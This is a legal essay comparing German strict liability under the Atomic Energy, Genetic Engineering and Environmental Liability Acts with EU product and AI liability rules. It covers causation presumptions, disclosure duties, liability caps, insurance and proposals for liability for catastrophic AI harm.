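# German strict liability for genetic engineering, nuclear power and environmental harm as a model for AI liability

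## What the three statutes make operators liable for, and why without fault

Three German statutes make the operators of technologies that can injure many people at once pay for the harm they cause, even when nobody was careless. The Atomic Energy Act (Atomgesetz, AtG) of 1959 covers nuclear installations, the Genetic Engineering Act (Gentechnikgesetz, GenTG) of 1990 covers work with genetically modified organisms, and the Environmental Liability Act (Umwelthaftungsgesetz, UmweltHG) of the same year covers power stations, chemical works, waste plants and similar sites. Lawyers in Germany and elsewhere in the EU have since drawn on these statutes to argue about who should pay for harm from artificial intelligence. The statutes differ a good deal in whom they make liable, for what, and which excuses they allow, so a proposal to copy "the German model" can mean several things.

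### Fault-based and strict liability

The default rule of German tort law, § 823 of the Civil Code, is based on fault. Anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person's life, body, health, freedom or property must pay for the damage. A neighbour injured by gas from a failed valve at a chemical works therefore has no claim under § 823, however serious the injury, if the company inspected the valve as a careful company would. Under strict liability (Gefährdungshaftung, literally "liability for endangering"), the company must pay anyway, because it ran a dangerous plant and that danger caused the injury.

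Zech (2013) explains in *Gefährdungshaftung und neue Technologien* that fault-based liability presupposes conduct that the law disapproves of, while strict liability attaches to creating an abstract danger, which the law permits. Zech points out that if courts tried to reach the same result as strict liability by raising the standard of care until no operator could meet it, they would in effect ban an activity that the legislature wanted to allow, because a breach of duty entitles the people at risk to an injunction.

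According to Zech, the main reason for holding a company liable without fault is that whoever profits from a dangerous activity should also bear its losses. There is also an economic argument. The state can write a sensible duty of care only if it knows which precautions are worth their cost, and the company usually knows more than the state about a complex technology. Strict liability leaves that calculation to the company, which then has a reason to estimate the likely harm and to scale the activity back if the losses exceed the gains. A reactor's neighbours, by contrast, can do almost nothing to avoid an accident.

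Because these arguments could otherwise justify strict liability for every activity, German writers reserve it for a "particular danger" beyond the ordinary risks of life. A danger can qualify because accidents are frequent (road traffic), because they can be very large (nuclear power) or because little is known about the risk (genetic engineering).

In Germany, only the legislature decides which dangers carry strict liability. German law has no general clause on strict liability, unlike the law of the United States, where courts can hold people strictly liable for an "abnormally dangerous activity". It has separate statutes for railways, cars, aircraft, medicines, mines and other sources of danger, and German courts do not extend them by analogy. A new technology can therefore cause harm for years before any such statute applies to it, a delay that the lawyer Klaus Vieweg named "legal lag".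 None of the three statutes discussed here covers AI itself. If an AI system runs a chemical plant, the plant's operator may be strictly liable for the plant, but not for the AI. Using the statutes as models for AI liability would therefore require new legislation.

### Engineered organisms: § 32 GenTG

§ 32 GenTG makes an operator liable when properties of an organism that result from genetic engineering work kill or injure a person or damage a thing. The Act defines both "organism" and "genetic engineering work" broadly. An organism is any biological unit that can multiply or transfer genetic material, including viruses and cell cultures. Genetic engineering work includes creating, multiplying, storing, destroying and disposing of a modified organism. The Act does not apply to the use of modified organisms on human beings.

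The harm has to come from the engineered property. If a laboratory makes a bacterium glow, and the bacterium then causes an infection that the unmodified strain would cause just as readily, the patient has no claim under § 32. Showing which property caused the harm can be hard, so the Act provides a presumption of causation to help the claimant.

The operator is liable, meaning whoever runs a genetic engineering facility, carries out genetic engineering work, releases modified organisms into the environment, or first markets a product containing them. Several operators of the same work are jointly liable. Zech notes that when a farmer sows modified seed, the operator is the company that marketed the seed, not the farmer. Zech cites this as a precedent for not holding consumers strictly liable for merely using a new technology, since they gain little from it and have little or no influence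 over its risks. Once the authorities have approved a product for the market, however, § 37 GenTG moves most claims into product liability law, so § 32 matters mainly for laboratories, field trials and products sold without approval.

Section 32 covers harm to life, body, health and property, but not purely financial loss. A grain dealer who loses export orders because of a scare about modified maize therefore has no claim under it. Harm to nature is covered only where it also affects somebody's property, but the owner may then recover restoration costs well above the value of the damaged thing.

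The operator has few defences. A victim's own carelessness reduces the award under the ordinary rule in § 254 of the Civil Code. The Act has no exception for force majeure, so an operator is still liable if an earthquake breaks open the laboratory.

### Nuclear incidents: § 25 AtG and the Paris Convention

Section 25 AtG contains only part of the liability rule, and the rest is in the Paris Convention of 1960, a treaty on nuclear liability among mostly western European states. Under the consolidated text of the Act that the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz published in 2021, German courts apply the Convention as domestic law whether or not it binds Germany internationally.

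In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Unofficial Consolidated Texts of the Paris and Brussels Supplementary Conventions as Amended* (2005), the operator of a nuclear installation is liable for damage "upon proof that such damage was caused by a nuclear incident" in the installation or involving nuclear substances that came from it. An incident is any occurrence, or series of occurrences with the same origin, that causes nuclear damage. Installations include reactors, fuel factories, reprocessing plants, storage and disposal sites, and plants being decommissioned. The rule therefore still applies in Germany, which shut its last power reactors in April 2023.

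The operator is the person the competent authority has designated or recognised as such, and § 17 AtG requires the authority to name that person in the licence, so victims need not investigate who controlled the reactor. A carrier of nuclear material can take the operator's place by written contract if the licensing authority approves before the journey begins.

Nuclear liability covers more kinds of harm than the two statutes of 1990. Besides death, injury and damage to property, "nuclear damage" now includes certain economic losses, the cost of restoring a damaged environment, income lost by people with a direct economic interest in using that environment, and the cost of preventive measures. It excludes damage to the installation itself and to property on the site that serves it. A 2004 protocol added the further kinds of damage and took effect for Germany on 1 January 2022, according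 to the entry for the *Protocol to amend the Convention on Third Party Liability* in the Dutch government's treaty register on Overheid.nl.

Germany allows nuclear operators fewer defences than the treaty does. Article 9 of the Convention exempts the operator from liability for damage directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection. Section 25(3) AtG disapplies that exemption, so a German operator must pay for such damage, though only up to the limit of the state's indemnity. The stricter rule covers damage in another country only if that country offers Germany equivalent treatment. Older accounts also mention severe natural disasters, which the Convention used to exempt and Germany did not. The 2004 protocol deleted the exemption for natural disasters, and the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung haftungsrechtlicher Vorschriften des Atomgesetzes und zur Änderung sonstiger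 Rechtsvorschriften* (2008) adjusted § 25(3) to match, with effect from the protocol's entry into force. The same amendment narrowed the defence of contributory fault, so that only intent or gross negligence by the victim reduces the claim.

Even within the AtG, liability without fault varies in strictness. Radiation outside the Convention, such as that from a hospital's X-ray machine, falls under the milder § 26. The possessor of the source is not liable if they can show that even the greatest care the circumstances required could not have prevented the event and that no protective device was defective or failed. Parliament removed this defence for materials that would count as nuclear fuel, radioactive products or waste under the nuclear treaties.

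The Convention also directs every claim to the operator, which lawyers call channelling. Victims may sue only the operator or, where national law allows, its insurer or other guarantor. If a cracked pump causes an accident, the victims cannot sue the company that made the pump, even if that company was grossly careless. The operator can recover what it pays only from an individual who acted with intent to cause nuclear damage, or where a contract expressly provides for recourse. The operator is liable for nuclear damage only under the Convention. The federal government's explanatory memorandum to the 2008 amendment, the Bundestag's *Drucksache 16/9077*, lists this "legal channelling" among the Convention's basic principles, alongside strict liability.

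Channelling gives victims a single, known defendant. It benefits the nuclear industry's suppliers more, because they can sell to a power station without fear of ruinous claims from the public. This fits the Convention's stated aim of compensating victims without hindering the development of nuclear energy. However, a careless supplier is not liable for an accident unless it has accepted liability by contract. The Genetic Engineering Act and the Environmental Liability Act contain no channelling. Both leave liability under other rules untouched, so a victim can sue the operator without proving fault and also sue a negligent supplier under § 823.

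### Industrial installations: § 1 UmweltHG

The Environmental Liability Act applies when an environmental effect from an installation listed in its Annex 1 kills or injures someone or damages a thing. An environmental effect is anything that spreads through soil, air or water, such as substances, vibrations, noise, pressure, radiation, gases, vapours or heat. Annex 1 lists nearly a hundred types of installation, many of them only above a minimum capacity. A plant below the threshold falls outside the Act however much damage it does, so anyone it harms must prove fault or rely on another special statute. The list gives operators and insurers certainty, but it can omit hazardous types of installation developed since its last revision.

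The owner of the installation (Inhaber) is liable, in practice the company that runs it. The Act also covers plants that are under construction or have closed, if the danger comes from them. Like § 32 GenTG, § 1 UmweltHG covers harm to life, body, health and property, but not purely financial loss. The Act also gives the same help to owners who restore damaged nature.

A factory is liable if its ordinary emissions make a neighbour ill, even if there was no accident and it kept within every limit in its permit. Parliament made an exception for some property damage but not for damage to health. Under § 5, if the plant was running as it should, owners must tolerate impairments to their property that are slight or reasonable given local conditions.

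Section 4 excludes liability for force majeure, which German courts interpret narrowly. The event must come from outside the business, through natural forces or the acts of third parties. It must also be so unusual that the operator did not have to expect it, and unpreventable even with the utmost reasonable care. An extraordinary flood might qualify, but a burst pipe or an employee's mistake never does, because both come from inside the business. This is the only one of the three regimes in which an outside catastrophe can by itself free the operator from liability.

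### Known dangers and doubtful science

In law, a development risk is a danger that the state of science and technology could not reveal when the defendant acted. Under fault-based liability, the victim bears this risk, because a defendant is not at fault for missing a danger that nobody could have recognised. Strict liability does not necessarily shift the risk to the defendant, because a legislature can drop the requirement of fault and still exempt unforeseeable dangers from liability.

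The three statutes contain no such excuse, but Zech shows that they omit it for different reasons. Nuclear liability belongs with the older rules for railways, cars and aircraft. Its drafters had known dangers in mind, but it also covers unknown ones because the claimant has to prove only that a nuclear incident caused the damage. Zech traces the two statutes of 1990 partly to doubt about whether science could reliably recognise the risks at all. Dieter Medicus, another private-law scholar, had written of "mistrust" of the state of science. The forerunner of these two statutes was the Medicines Act, which made drug companies strictly liable after thalidomide, sold in Germany as Contergan, had injured thousands of children in a way the manufacturer's defenders called unforeseeable.

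The three statutes have the same practical result but rest on different reasons, and those reasons matter when the statutes serve as a model for another technology. A comparison with nuclear power relies on the size of a danger that people already understand, whereas a comparison with genetic engineering works even where the size of the danger is disputed, because uncertainty was one of the grounds for the statute.

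Some economists object that liability for unknowable harm cannot change behaviour, because no company can take precautions against a danger it has never heard of. Zech, building on the Austrian lawyer Helmut Koziol, replies that a company using an untested technology knows that the risks are unexplored. It can wait, pay for research, or proceed with more than usual care. That seems right for technologies that are visibly new. It is less convincing for something like asbestos, which people long took to be harmless. In such cases, the argument for strict liability has to rest on who should bear the loss.

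Under the Product Liability Act (Produkthaftungsgesetz), by contrast, a manufacturer is liable for defective products without proof of fault, but escapes liability if science and technology could not have revealed the defect when the product went on sale. This defence comes from a political compromise in the European directive of 1985. For modified organisms sold with official approval, § 37(2) GenTG replaces §§ 32 to 36 with the Product Liability Act. On its own, this would have shifted development risks back to consumers once a product went on sale. The second sentence of § 37(2) prevents this by denying the defence to the manufacturer who holds the approval if the defect results from genetic engineering work.

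Zech explains the exception by the different purposes of the two kinds of liability. Product liability corrects an imbalance between a manufacturer who knows the product and a buyer who does not. A development risk creates no such imbalance, because neither of them knows about it. Liability for a technology is meant for ignorance that everyone shares. Even with the exception, the buyer still has to show that the product was defective, which § 32 does not require. Approved medicines fall under the Medicines Act instead (§ 37(1)). The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, keeps the development-risk defence as the default but lets member states retain existing exceptions.

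### The Constitutional Court on "basic risk"

On 24 November 2010, the Federal Constitutional Court decided whether the constitution allows the legislature to burden the genetic engineering industry because of dangers that nobody has demonstrated. The state government of Saxony-Anhalt had challenged amendments to the GenTG, and the court upheld all the challenged provisions. These were definitions that extended the Act to accidental offspring of modified plants, a public register of the fields where such plants grow, duties of care for people who handle them, and one liability rule, § 36a.

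Section 36a belongs to the law of neighbours and is separate from the strict liability in § 32, which the court did not review. It defines when pollen or seed from genetically modified crops counts as a substantial interference with a neighbouring farm, for example because the farmer can no longer sell the harvest or label it organic or "without genetic engineering". The neighbour can then demand compensation without proving fault. Buchholz (2025), a legal opinion for VLOG, an association of producers of food made without genetic engineering, also treats the two kinds of claim separately.

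The judgment's reasoning is relevant beyond § 36a. The court held that genetic engineering intervenes in the elementary structures of life and that its consequences are hard or impossible to reverse once modified material has spread. The legislature could therefore assume a "basic risk" (Basisrisiko), a general risk attached to the technology as such, without scientific proof that a given organism or its descendants were dangerous. While the long-term effects remained unclear, the legislature also had a special duty of care towards the public and future generations. This reasoning gives constitutional backing to precautionary rules, including liability rules, in a field where science has not settled the danger. It does not oblige parliament to choose strict liability, and the court tied it closely to living things that reproduce and spread.

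A legislature may also revise its view of the basic risk. Buchholz wrote in response to plans to deregulate plants made with new genomic techniques, such as targeted gene editing. In December 2025, negotiators for the EU's member states and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to exempt many of these plants from most rules on genetically modified organisms, if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. How far § 32 applied to such plants would depend on whether German law still counted creating them as genetic engineering work.

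## How a claimant proves the cause of the harm

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove fault but still has to show that the operator's plant, organism or reactor caused the injury. In pollution cases, this is often the hardest part. Scientists may not fully understand what a pollutant does to the body, and an illness can take years to appear and have several causes. Sellmann, in *Grundzüge des neuen Umwelthaftungsgesetzes*, a 1992 introduction to the UmweltHG, reports that people had seldom sued over illness from pollution because causation was so hard to prove. Courts more often awarded damages for harm to property, such as soiled house walls or cattle poisoned by contaminated pasture.

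The GenTG and the UmweltHG, both from 1990, make proof easier through presumptions of causation and rights to information. The UmweltHG's presumption is much broader than the GenTG's, and nuclear law has no such presumption.

### When a court presumes that a plant caused the harm

Under § 6(1) of the Bundestag's *Umwelthaftungsgesetz* (1990), a court presumes that an installation caused the harm if it was capable of doing so in the circumstances of the case. It is not enough that installations of this type can cause such harm. The court looks at how the installation was running, its equipment, the type and concentration of the substances it used and released, the weather, the time and place of the harm, the pattern of the injury, and any other evidence for or against the installation as the cause.

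Suppose a woman lives 400 metres from a factory that coats metal parts and falls under Annex 1 of the Act. The factory emits a solvent that can damage nerves, and her hands and feet go numb. According to Sellmann, the Act requires her to prove that the factory released the solvent, that it reached her at about the time she fell ill, and that it can cause this kind of numbness. Emission records, wind measurements and a medical report might prove this. Epidemiological studies can also help, but they give only a percentage probability.

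A claimant who blames a factory's solvent for her nerve damage must prove that the factory was capable of causing it. If she does, the court presumes that the solvent caused the damage. Otherwise, the court treats the cause as unexplained and she loses.

### How the operator can defeat the presumption

The presumption does not apply if the company proves that the factory was running as it should (§ 6(2)). This means showing that it complied with its special operating duties and that nothing disrupted its operations. Special operating duties are those in permits, official orders and legislation that serve to prevent the kind of emission at issue, such as a limit on solvent in the exhaust air.

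A second presumption helps the company show that it complied with its operating duties. Where a permit or the law prescribes checks on a duty, the court presumes compliance if the company carried out the checks during the relevant period and they gave no sign of a breach, or if the emission took place more than ten years before the claim. The company must still show that there was no disruption. If a filter failed for three weeks in February, the neighbour keeps the benefit of the presumption of causation, even if nobody was to blame.

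A company that proves it operated properly is still strictly liable for harm from its ordinary emissions, but the neighbour must then prove the causal link in full. People can therefore claim for slow harm from lawful emissions, but without the presumption of causation, the Act's main help with proof, even though the cause of such harm is often the hardest to prove. Sellmann did not expect this to limit the presumption to accidents, because he doubted that many companies could prove they had met every duty.

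The company can also point to another circumstance that was capable of causing the harm (§ 7). Diabetes, for example, often damages the nerves in the hands and feet. If the neighbour has diabetes and it could have caused her numbness, given how and when the numbness developed, the presumption no longer applies. The company does not have to prove that diabetes was the actual or even the more likely cause. The same test applies to the factory and the diabetes, so a court that interprets "capable" broadly makes the presumption easier to raise but also easier to defeat.

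Another plant does not count as such a circumstance, so if two coating factories could each have caused the illness, neither can escape the presumption by blaming the other. Sellmann cites a case from the Swiss canton of Valais, where apricot growers blamed several aluminium works for lost harvests. Experts found that the works' fluoride emissions could harm the apricots, but that the trees' genetic make-up and general pollution also played a part. Sellmann would apply § 6(1) to each of the works. The Act does not determine how much each would have to pay, so the general law of damages applies. The government's draft contained a rule on this, but Parliament dropped it after the federal states demanded a stricter one.

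### Modified organisms and radiation

Under § 34 of the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Regelung der Gentechnik* (1990), a claimant must first prove that a genetically modified organism caused the harm. The court then presumes that the organism's engineered properties, rather than its natural ones, were responsible. Suppose a cleaner at a laboratory that works with modified bacteria develops an infection. The cleaner has to prove that the laboratory's bacteria caused it, and not a strain picked up elsewhere, but does not have to prove which of the bacteria's properties made them harmful.

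The laboratory can rebut the presumption by showing that the bacterium's other properties are the likely cause. This is easier than under the general rule in § 292 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which requires full proof that the presumed fact is untrue. It is harder than under § 7 UmweltHG, where it is enough to show another circumstance capable of causing the harm.

An AI liability rule closely modelled on § 34 would require the victim to prove that an AI system caused the injury. It would then presume that the system's AI, rather than, say, a worn mechanical part, was responsible. The wording of § 34 does not support a presumption that the system caused the injury.

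Of the three regimes, nuclear law gives victims the least help with proving causation, although it allows operators very few defences. It contains no presumption that radiation from an installation caused an illness. Victims cannot rely on § 6 UmweltHG either, because § 18(2) of that Act excludes nuclear incidents where nuclear liability law governs the damage. If a nuclear incident and another event together cause damage that cannot reasonably be separated, Article 3 of the Paris Convention treats all of it as nuclear damage. But the victim still has to prove that the nuclear incident contributed. That may be simple for contaminated farmland next to a damaged reactor, but it is much harder for a cancer that appears fifteen years later, since doctors usually cannot tell from a tumour whether radiation caused it.

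### Rights to information

A neighbour rarely knows what a factory has emitted. Under § 8 UmweltHG, she can demand information from the owner if facts justify assuming that the factory caused the harm and she needs the information to establish a claim. The owner has to describe the equipment, the type and concentration of the substances used or released, any other effects of the factory, and its special operating duties. If the answer seems incomplete, wrong or insufficient, or does not come within a reasonable time, she can inspect the owner's documents.

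Under § 9, the claimant can also ask for information from the authorities that license or monitor the plant or keep records of pollution. Section 10 gives an owner facing a claim similar rights against the claimant, the authorities and the owners of other plants, for example to work out what another company should contribute.

Both owners and authorities can refuse to disclose information on grounds of secrecy. An owner may do so if the law requires the information to be kept secret, or if the owner or a third party has an overriding interest in secrecy. The factory might be able to protect the recipe of its coating, but would probably find it harder to justify hiding how much solvent it released.

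Section 35 GenTG gives victims similar claims against the operator and the authorities, with a similar exception for secrecy. The operator has to explain the type and course of its genetic engineering work. Section 35 contains no express right to inspect documents and gives the operator no claims of its own.

### Disclosure and presumptions in EU law

On 28 September 2022, the European Commission proposed two directives that used disclosure and presumptions to help people harmed by AI. The directive revising the rules on defective products became law, but the AI Liability Directive did not.

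The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products in general, including software and AI systems. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant, within limits that protect trade secrets. Under Article 10, the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the court presumes some of these in the following situations:

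| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the harm | The product was defective |
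| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions. A defendant that ignores its duty to disclose takes a greater risk than under the German statutes, because the court can presume a defect. Section 8 UmweltHG contains no such presumption if an owner fails to disclose, so the claimant would have to enforce the right to information.

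In *Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2023), the German states' working group "Digitaler Neustart" criticised the Commission's draft for extending these rules to ordinary products as well as AI. It also suggested deleting the presumption for excessively difficult cases unless legislators could make it more precise. The group argued that experts can examine whatever a company discloses, and that a company has less reason to disclose anything if the court may presume a defect regardless. The final directive kept the presumption.

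The proposed AI Liability Directive would have kept fault-based liability but made one link in the chain of causation easier to prove. Suppose an AI system that examines hospital scans misses a tumour. Under Article 4, the patient would have had to prove that the provider breached a relevant duty, such as one on the quality of training data, and that the breach could reasonably have influenced the system's output. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the system to miss the tumour. The patient would still have had to prove that missing the tumour made the illness worse.

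For high-risk AI systems, as defined in the AI Act, Article 3 would also have allowed courts to order disclosure, even before the victim sued. If a defendant refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care. For other AI systems, the presumption in Article 4 would have applied only if the court considered it "excessively difficult" for the claimant to prove the link between fault and output. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, called this condition too vague in *Drucksache 486/22 (Beschluss)* (2022). It also warned that claimants might sometimes face more difficulty with high-risk systems, because the presumption for those systems required the breach of a duty on a closed list.

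The Commission announced in its work programme of 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it.

These European rules resemble the German ones, but there is little sign that their drafters borrowed from the UmweltHG or the GenTG. When the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ considered how to fit disclosure into German law, it looked to claims for evidence in patent, copyright and competition law. It compared the presumption that a defect caused typical harm to the *Anscheinsbeweis*, the German courts' practice of inferring a cause from a typical course of events. The lawyer Clemens Danda writes in the opening chapter of *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (Ebers, Gsell and colleagues, 2025) that the new evidence rules partly follow existing national approaches, but this remark is too general to establish a link with either 1990 statute.

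The German and European presumptions also differ in what they cover. The presumption in section 6 UmweltHG covers the whole causal path from the plant to the injury, while much of the help in the European texts concerns fault or defect, which a claimant under the German statutes would not have to prove.

### Networked systems

All these presumptions require the claimant to identify a plant, an organism, a product or an AI system. In *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz*, Zech doubts that victims of AI will always be able to do so. Writing in 2020, he accepts that presumptions of causation help, but points out that liability still depends on identifying a particular party that caused the harm, and therefore a particular system. This becomes harder as systems exchange more data.

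When a robot injures someone, the victim can identify the machine, and through it the manufacturer and the operator. It is harder to establish what influenced the machine. Suppose a self-driving car brakes too late because another car or a traffic platform sent it false data. A court could rightly find that the car that braked late caused the collision, but its operator would pay for somebody else's error, and the supplier of the data would have little reason to take more care. In other cases, nobody may be able to identify a responsible system, which leaves the victim to bear the loss.

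A rule like section 7 UmweltHG would partly solve this problem. If the victim could show that each of three platforms was capable of causing the crash, the platforms could not escape the presumption by blaming one another. But the victim would have to find the three platforms first. The UmweltHG has the same weakness when pollutants from many distant sources mix, and Sellmann observed that this is why it left the vast damage to Germany's forests uncompensated.

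Whether networked AI resembles the forests or the solvent factory depends partly on record-keeping. Logs of the data that each system sent and received could serve the same purpose as emission records and wind measurements, perhaps more precisely. The product liability rules encourage such logging because a court can presume a defect if a product lacks a recording function that the law requires, as the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ noted of the draft.

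The exception for proper operation would work badly for AI. A learning system can behave in ways nobody foresaw, even if its operator has met every duty and no component has failed. An AI law that copied § 6(2) would remove the presumption of causation in these cases, unless the legislature counted the unexpected behaviour itself as a disruption.

The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ nevertheless considered evidence rules the right remedy, because it thought AI mainly makes causes harder to trace rather than increasing the potential for harm. Zech replies, in effect, that some causes will remain untraceable under any evidence rule. For such cases, Zech suggests accident insurance that would pay once the victim proves that a system of an insured type caused the harm, even if the victim cannot show which one.

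## Liability caps, compulsory financial cover and state indemnity

A victim who has proved the cause of an injury may still not receive full compensation. The GenTG and the UmweltHG cap an operator's liability for a single incident, and some operators could not pay even the capped amount. Nuclear law sets no general cap for German operators and requires them to have financial cover before they can get a licence.

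### How much an operator can owe

Under § 33 of the *GenTG*, an operator owes at most €85 million per incident for personal injury and property damage combined. § 15 of the *UmweltHG*, as printed in Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg's *Umwelthaftungsgesetz (UmweltHG)* (2017), sets two caps of €85 million, one for death and injury and one for property damage. If the claims exceed a cap, every award is reduced by the same proportion, however severe the injury.

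The caps limit only strict liability. A victim who can prove negligence may claim the remaining damages under § 823 of the Civil Code, which has no cap.

German nuclear operators face unlimited liability under § 31 AtG, with some exceptions set out in the consolidated Act from the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz. For damage due to armed conflict or insurrection, the operator owes no more than €2.5 billion. For damage in another country, liability is unlimited only if that country offers Germany equivalent treatment. Owners of damaged property recover its ordinary value and the cost of making it safe from radiation. The Paris Convention requires a minimum of €700 million and lets states go higher.

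Germany used to cap nuclear liability as well. A bill before the Bundestag proposed raising the cap from DM 500 million to DM 1 billion, and the maximum compulsory cover from DM 120 million to DM 500 million. Parliament abolished the cap by an Act of 22 May 1985. A later Bundestag paper linked the abolition to the principle in § 249 of the Civil Code that a victim should recover the whole loss, and argued that a risk as high as that of a nuclear accident therefore calls for the highest possible cover. Parliament nevertheless put caps into both 1990 statutes.

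### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Section 13 AtG requires the licensing authority to set the amount of cover for each installation in proportion to its danger, up to €2.5 billion, and to review it every two years. If the operator does not prove by the authority's deadline that it holds this cover, the authority must revoke the licence.

While Germany's power reactors were running, a pool of insurers provided about the first €256 million of this cover. The parent companies of the nuclear operators (E.ON, RWE, EnBW and Vattenfall) guaranteed the remaining €2.24 billion under a mutual agreement signed in 2001. If an operator and its own parent could not pay, the other parent companies had to.

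Under § 34 AtG, the federal government must indemnify the operator against any claims that the cover does not include or cannot meet. The indemnity is also limited to €2.5 billion, minus whatever the cover pays. If a power station's cover pays out in full, the government owes nothing. The indemnity matters more for a small installation. If the authority has set its cover at €100 million, the government may have to pay up to €2.4 billion.

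The indemnity requires the operator to follow the ministry's instructions when negotiating with victims. The government can reclaim what it paid if the operator's management caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence, or if the operator held less cover than the authority had required. The indemnity covers pain and suffering only where an injury is so severe that refusing compensation would be grossly unfair.

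Above €2.5 billion, victims depend on the operator's own assets. These assets are the last layer of cover under the Act, but the mutual guarantee drew on them earlier, before the other utilities had to pay. If the money is likely to run out, § 35 leaves Parliament to decide by law how to divide it. Until then, the government can issue only the rules needed to prevent hardship. Claims for death or injury brought within ten years take priority over later ones, which disadvantages people whose cancer appears after fifteen years.

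### A €400 million accident

Suppose one incident injures many people, and their claims add up to €400 million. One of them has a claim for €200,000. If nobody can prove negligence and the operator can pay what it owes, the three statutes give these results:

| Statute | Total the operator owes | Payment per euro of loss | Payment on the €200,000 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenTG | €85 million | about 21 cents | €42,500 |
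| UmweltHG | €85 million | about 21 cents | €42,500 |
| AtG | €400 million | 100 cents | €200,000 |

Under the two 1990 statutes, the victims, their health insurers and the welfare system bear €315 million of the loss. With the cover that power reactors used to have, the insurance pool would have paid about €256 million of the nuclear claims. The operator, its parent or the other utilities would have paid the remaining €144 million, and the federal government would have paid nothing.

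The two €85 million rules give different results when there is also property damage. If the same incident also destroys €100 million worth of buildings, all claimants under the GenTG share a single €85 million for €500 million of claims, so each gets 17 cents per euro claimed. Under the UmweltHG, the injured still get about 21 cents per euro, and the owners of the buildings get 85 cents.

A liability cap also does not guarantee that the company can pay the capped amount. A biotechnology start-up with €10 million in assets and no insurance could pay its victims at most 2.5 cents per euro of a €400 million loss.

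### Cover duties without ordinances

Both 1990 statutes were meant to deal with insolvent operators. Section 19 UmweltHG requires owners of installations listed in Annex 2 to hold liability insurance, a federal or state guarantee, or a comparable bank guarantee. An owner who fails to do so faces up to a year in prison, and the authority can close the plant. But § 20 leaves the starting date and the amount of cover to an ordinance that the federal government must issue with the Bundesrat's consent. The government appears never to have issued one, and without a starting date the duty has no practical effect.

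Section 36 GenTG similarly requires the government to issue an ordinance making financial cover compulsory for anyone who releases modified organisms or runs a facility at safety levels 2 to 4 (all but the least dangerous). Federal and state governments and other public bodies are exempt. The government seems never to have issued this ordinance either. In February 2025, the Justice Ministry was still asking insurers whether one was needed. According to Lobbyregister's *Deckungsvorsorgepflicht für gentechnische Anlagen* (2025), an entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register, the ministry is examining whether to introduce the duty. The entry was still current on 30 June 2026, but the insurers filed it in May 2025, so it is weak evidence of what the ministry now intends.

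The German Insurance Association (GDV) advised against an ordinance. In its 25 April letter to the ministry, *Gentechnikgesetz (GenTG)* (2025), it said that about 2,000 facilities at levels 2 to 4 received approval in 2024, and assumed that most were exempt because they belonged to universities and other public bodies. It reported that cover was available for the rest, such as drug companies, and that it knew of no shortage or trouble with unpaid claims.

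According to the same letter, few insurers offer this cover, because the risk is unusual and the liability "very strict", and many general business policies now exclude genetic engineering. A company with such a policy has to negotiate with its insurer, which assesses the individual risk and then either waives all or part of the exclusion or sells a separate policy. The association warned that an ordinance would limit the terms insurers could offer, raise prices and perhaps reduce supply, so that some facilities might have to close for lack of insurance.

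The association represents insurers, who have an interest in choosing their own risks and terms. Its warning is plausible for a market with so few sellers, but its reassurance is harder to accept. It has no statistics on genetic engineering facilities, and its members do not record separately which ones they insure, so it cannot say how many private laboratories have no cover. There may also be no known problems only because there have been few accidents.

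### The dispute over caps

The usual argument for a cap is that insurers need to know the most they could lose. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies conditions for insurability that go back to Berliner's 1982 work, including a bounded maximum loss and a premium that both sides can accept. Insurers have to hold capital against the worst case, so if it has no limit, they will charge a great deal or refuse cover.

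This is a good argument for limiting insurance, but a weaker one for limiting liability. German nuclear law separates the two. The insurers in the pool knew they would never pay more than their share, while the operator remained liable for everything above it. A cap also doesn't ensure that insurers will take part, since many German policies exclude genetic engineering despite the €85 million limit. A cap on liability mainly protects the company and its investors from ruin. Whether the law should do that depends on how much the public wants the activity to continue.

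An €85 million cap on strict liability would leave €315 million of the losses from a €400 million accident uncovered, and it can also weaken the incentive to prevent the accident. Suppose a chemical company could spend €10 million on a system that removes a 5 per cent chance of such an accident. The system prevents an expected loss of €20 million, so it is worth buying. But under the cap it saves the company only €4.25 million in expected liability, and a company that considers only that figure will not buy it. Fault-based liability, which is uncapped, reduces this problem because omitting a safety measure that is plainly worth its cost may be negligent, though victims would have to prove the negligence.

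In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), a paper on AI, the independent researcher Cristian Trout answers the point about incentives by noting that a company can never lose more than it owns, so its assets already act as a cap. A chemical firm worth €50 million would make the same calculation about the safety system with an €85 million cap as with no cap. Trout would therefore set the cap well above what the liable companies could pay and make them insure up to it. The European Parliament likewise combined caps with compulsory insurance in its 2020 proposal for AI. By Trout's reasoning, the German statutes of 1990 are poorly designed, because they lack working compulsory insurance and their €85 million cap is far below the assets of a large chemical group.

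### Nuclear liability as a model for catastrophic AI

Trout proposes that developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, be strictly liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences". These are events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). Nobody else would be liable to the victims, which resembles channelling in nuclear law.

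Trout defends the cap partly by arguing that premiums would be prohibitive without it. Trout also doubts that a cap far above about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects that they would probably just reduce their activity. That may be right, but someone who thinks the activity is too dangerous at its present scale would see that reduction as an argument against the cap.

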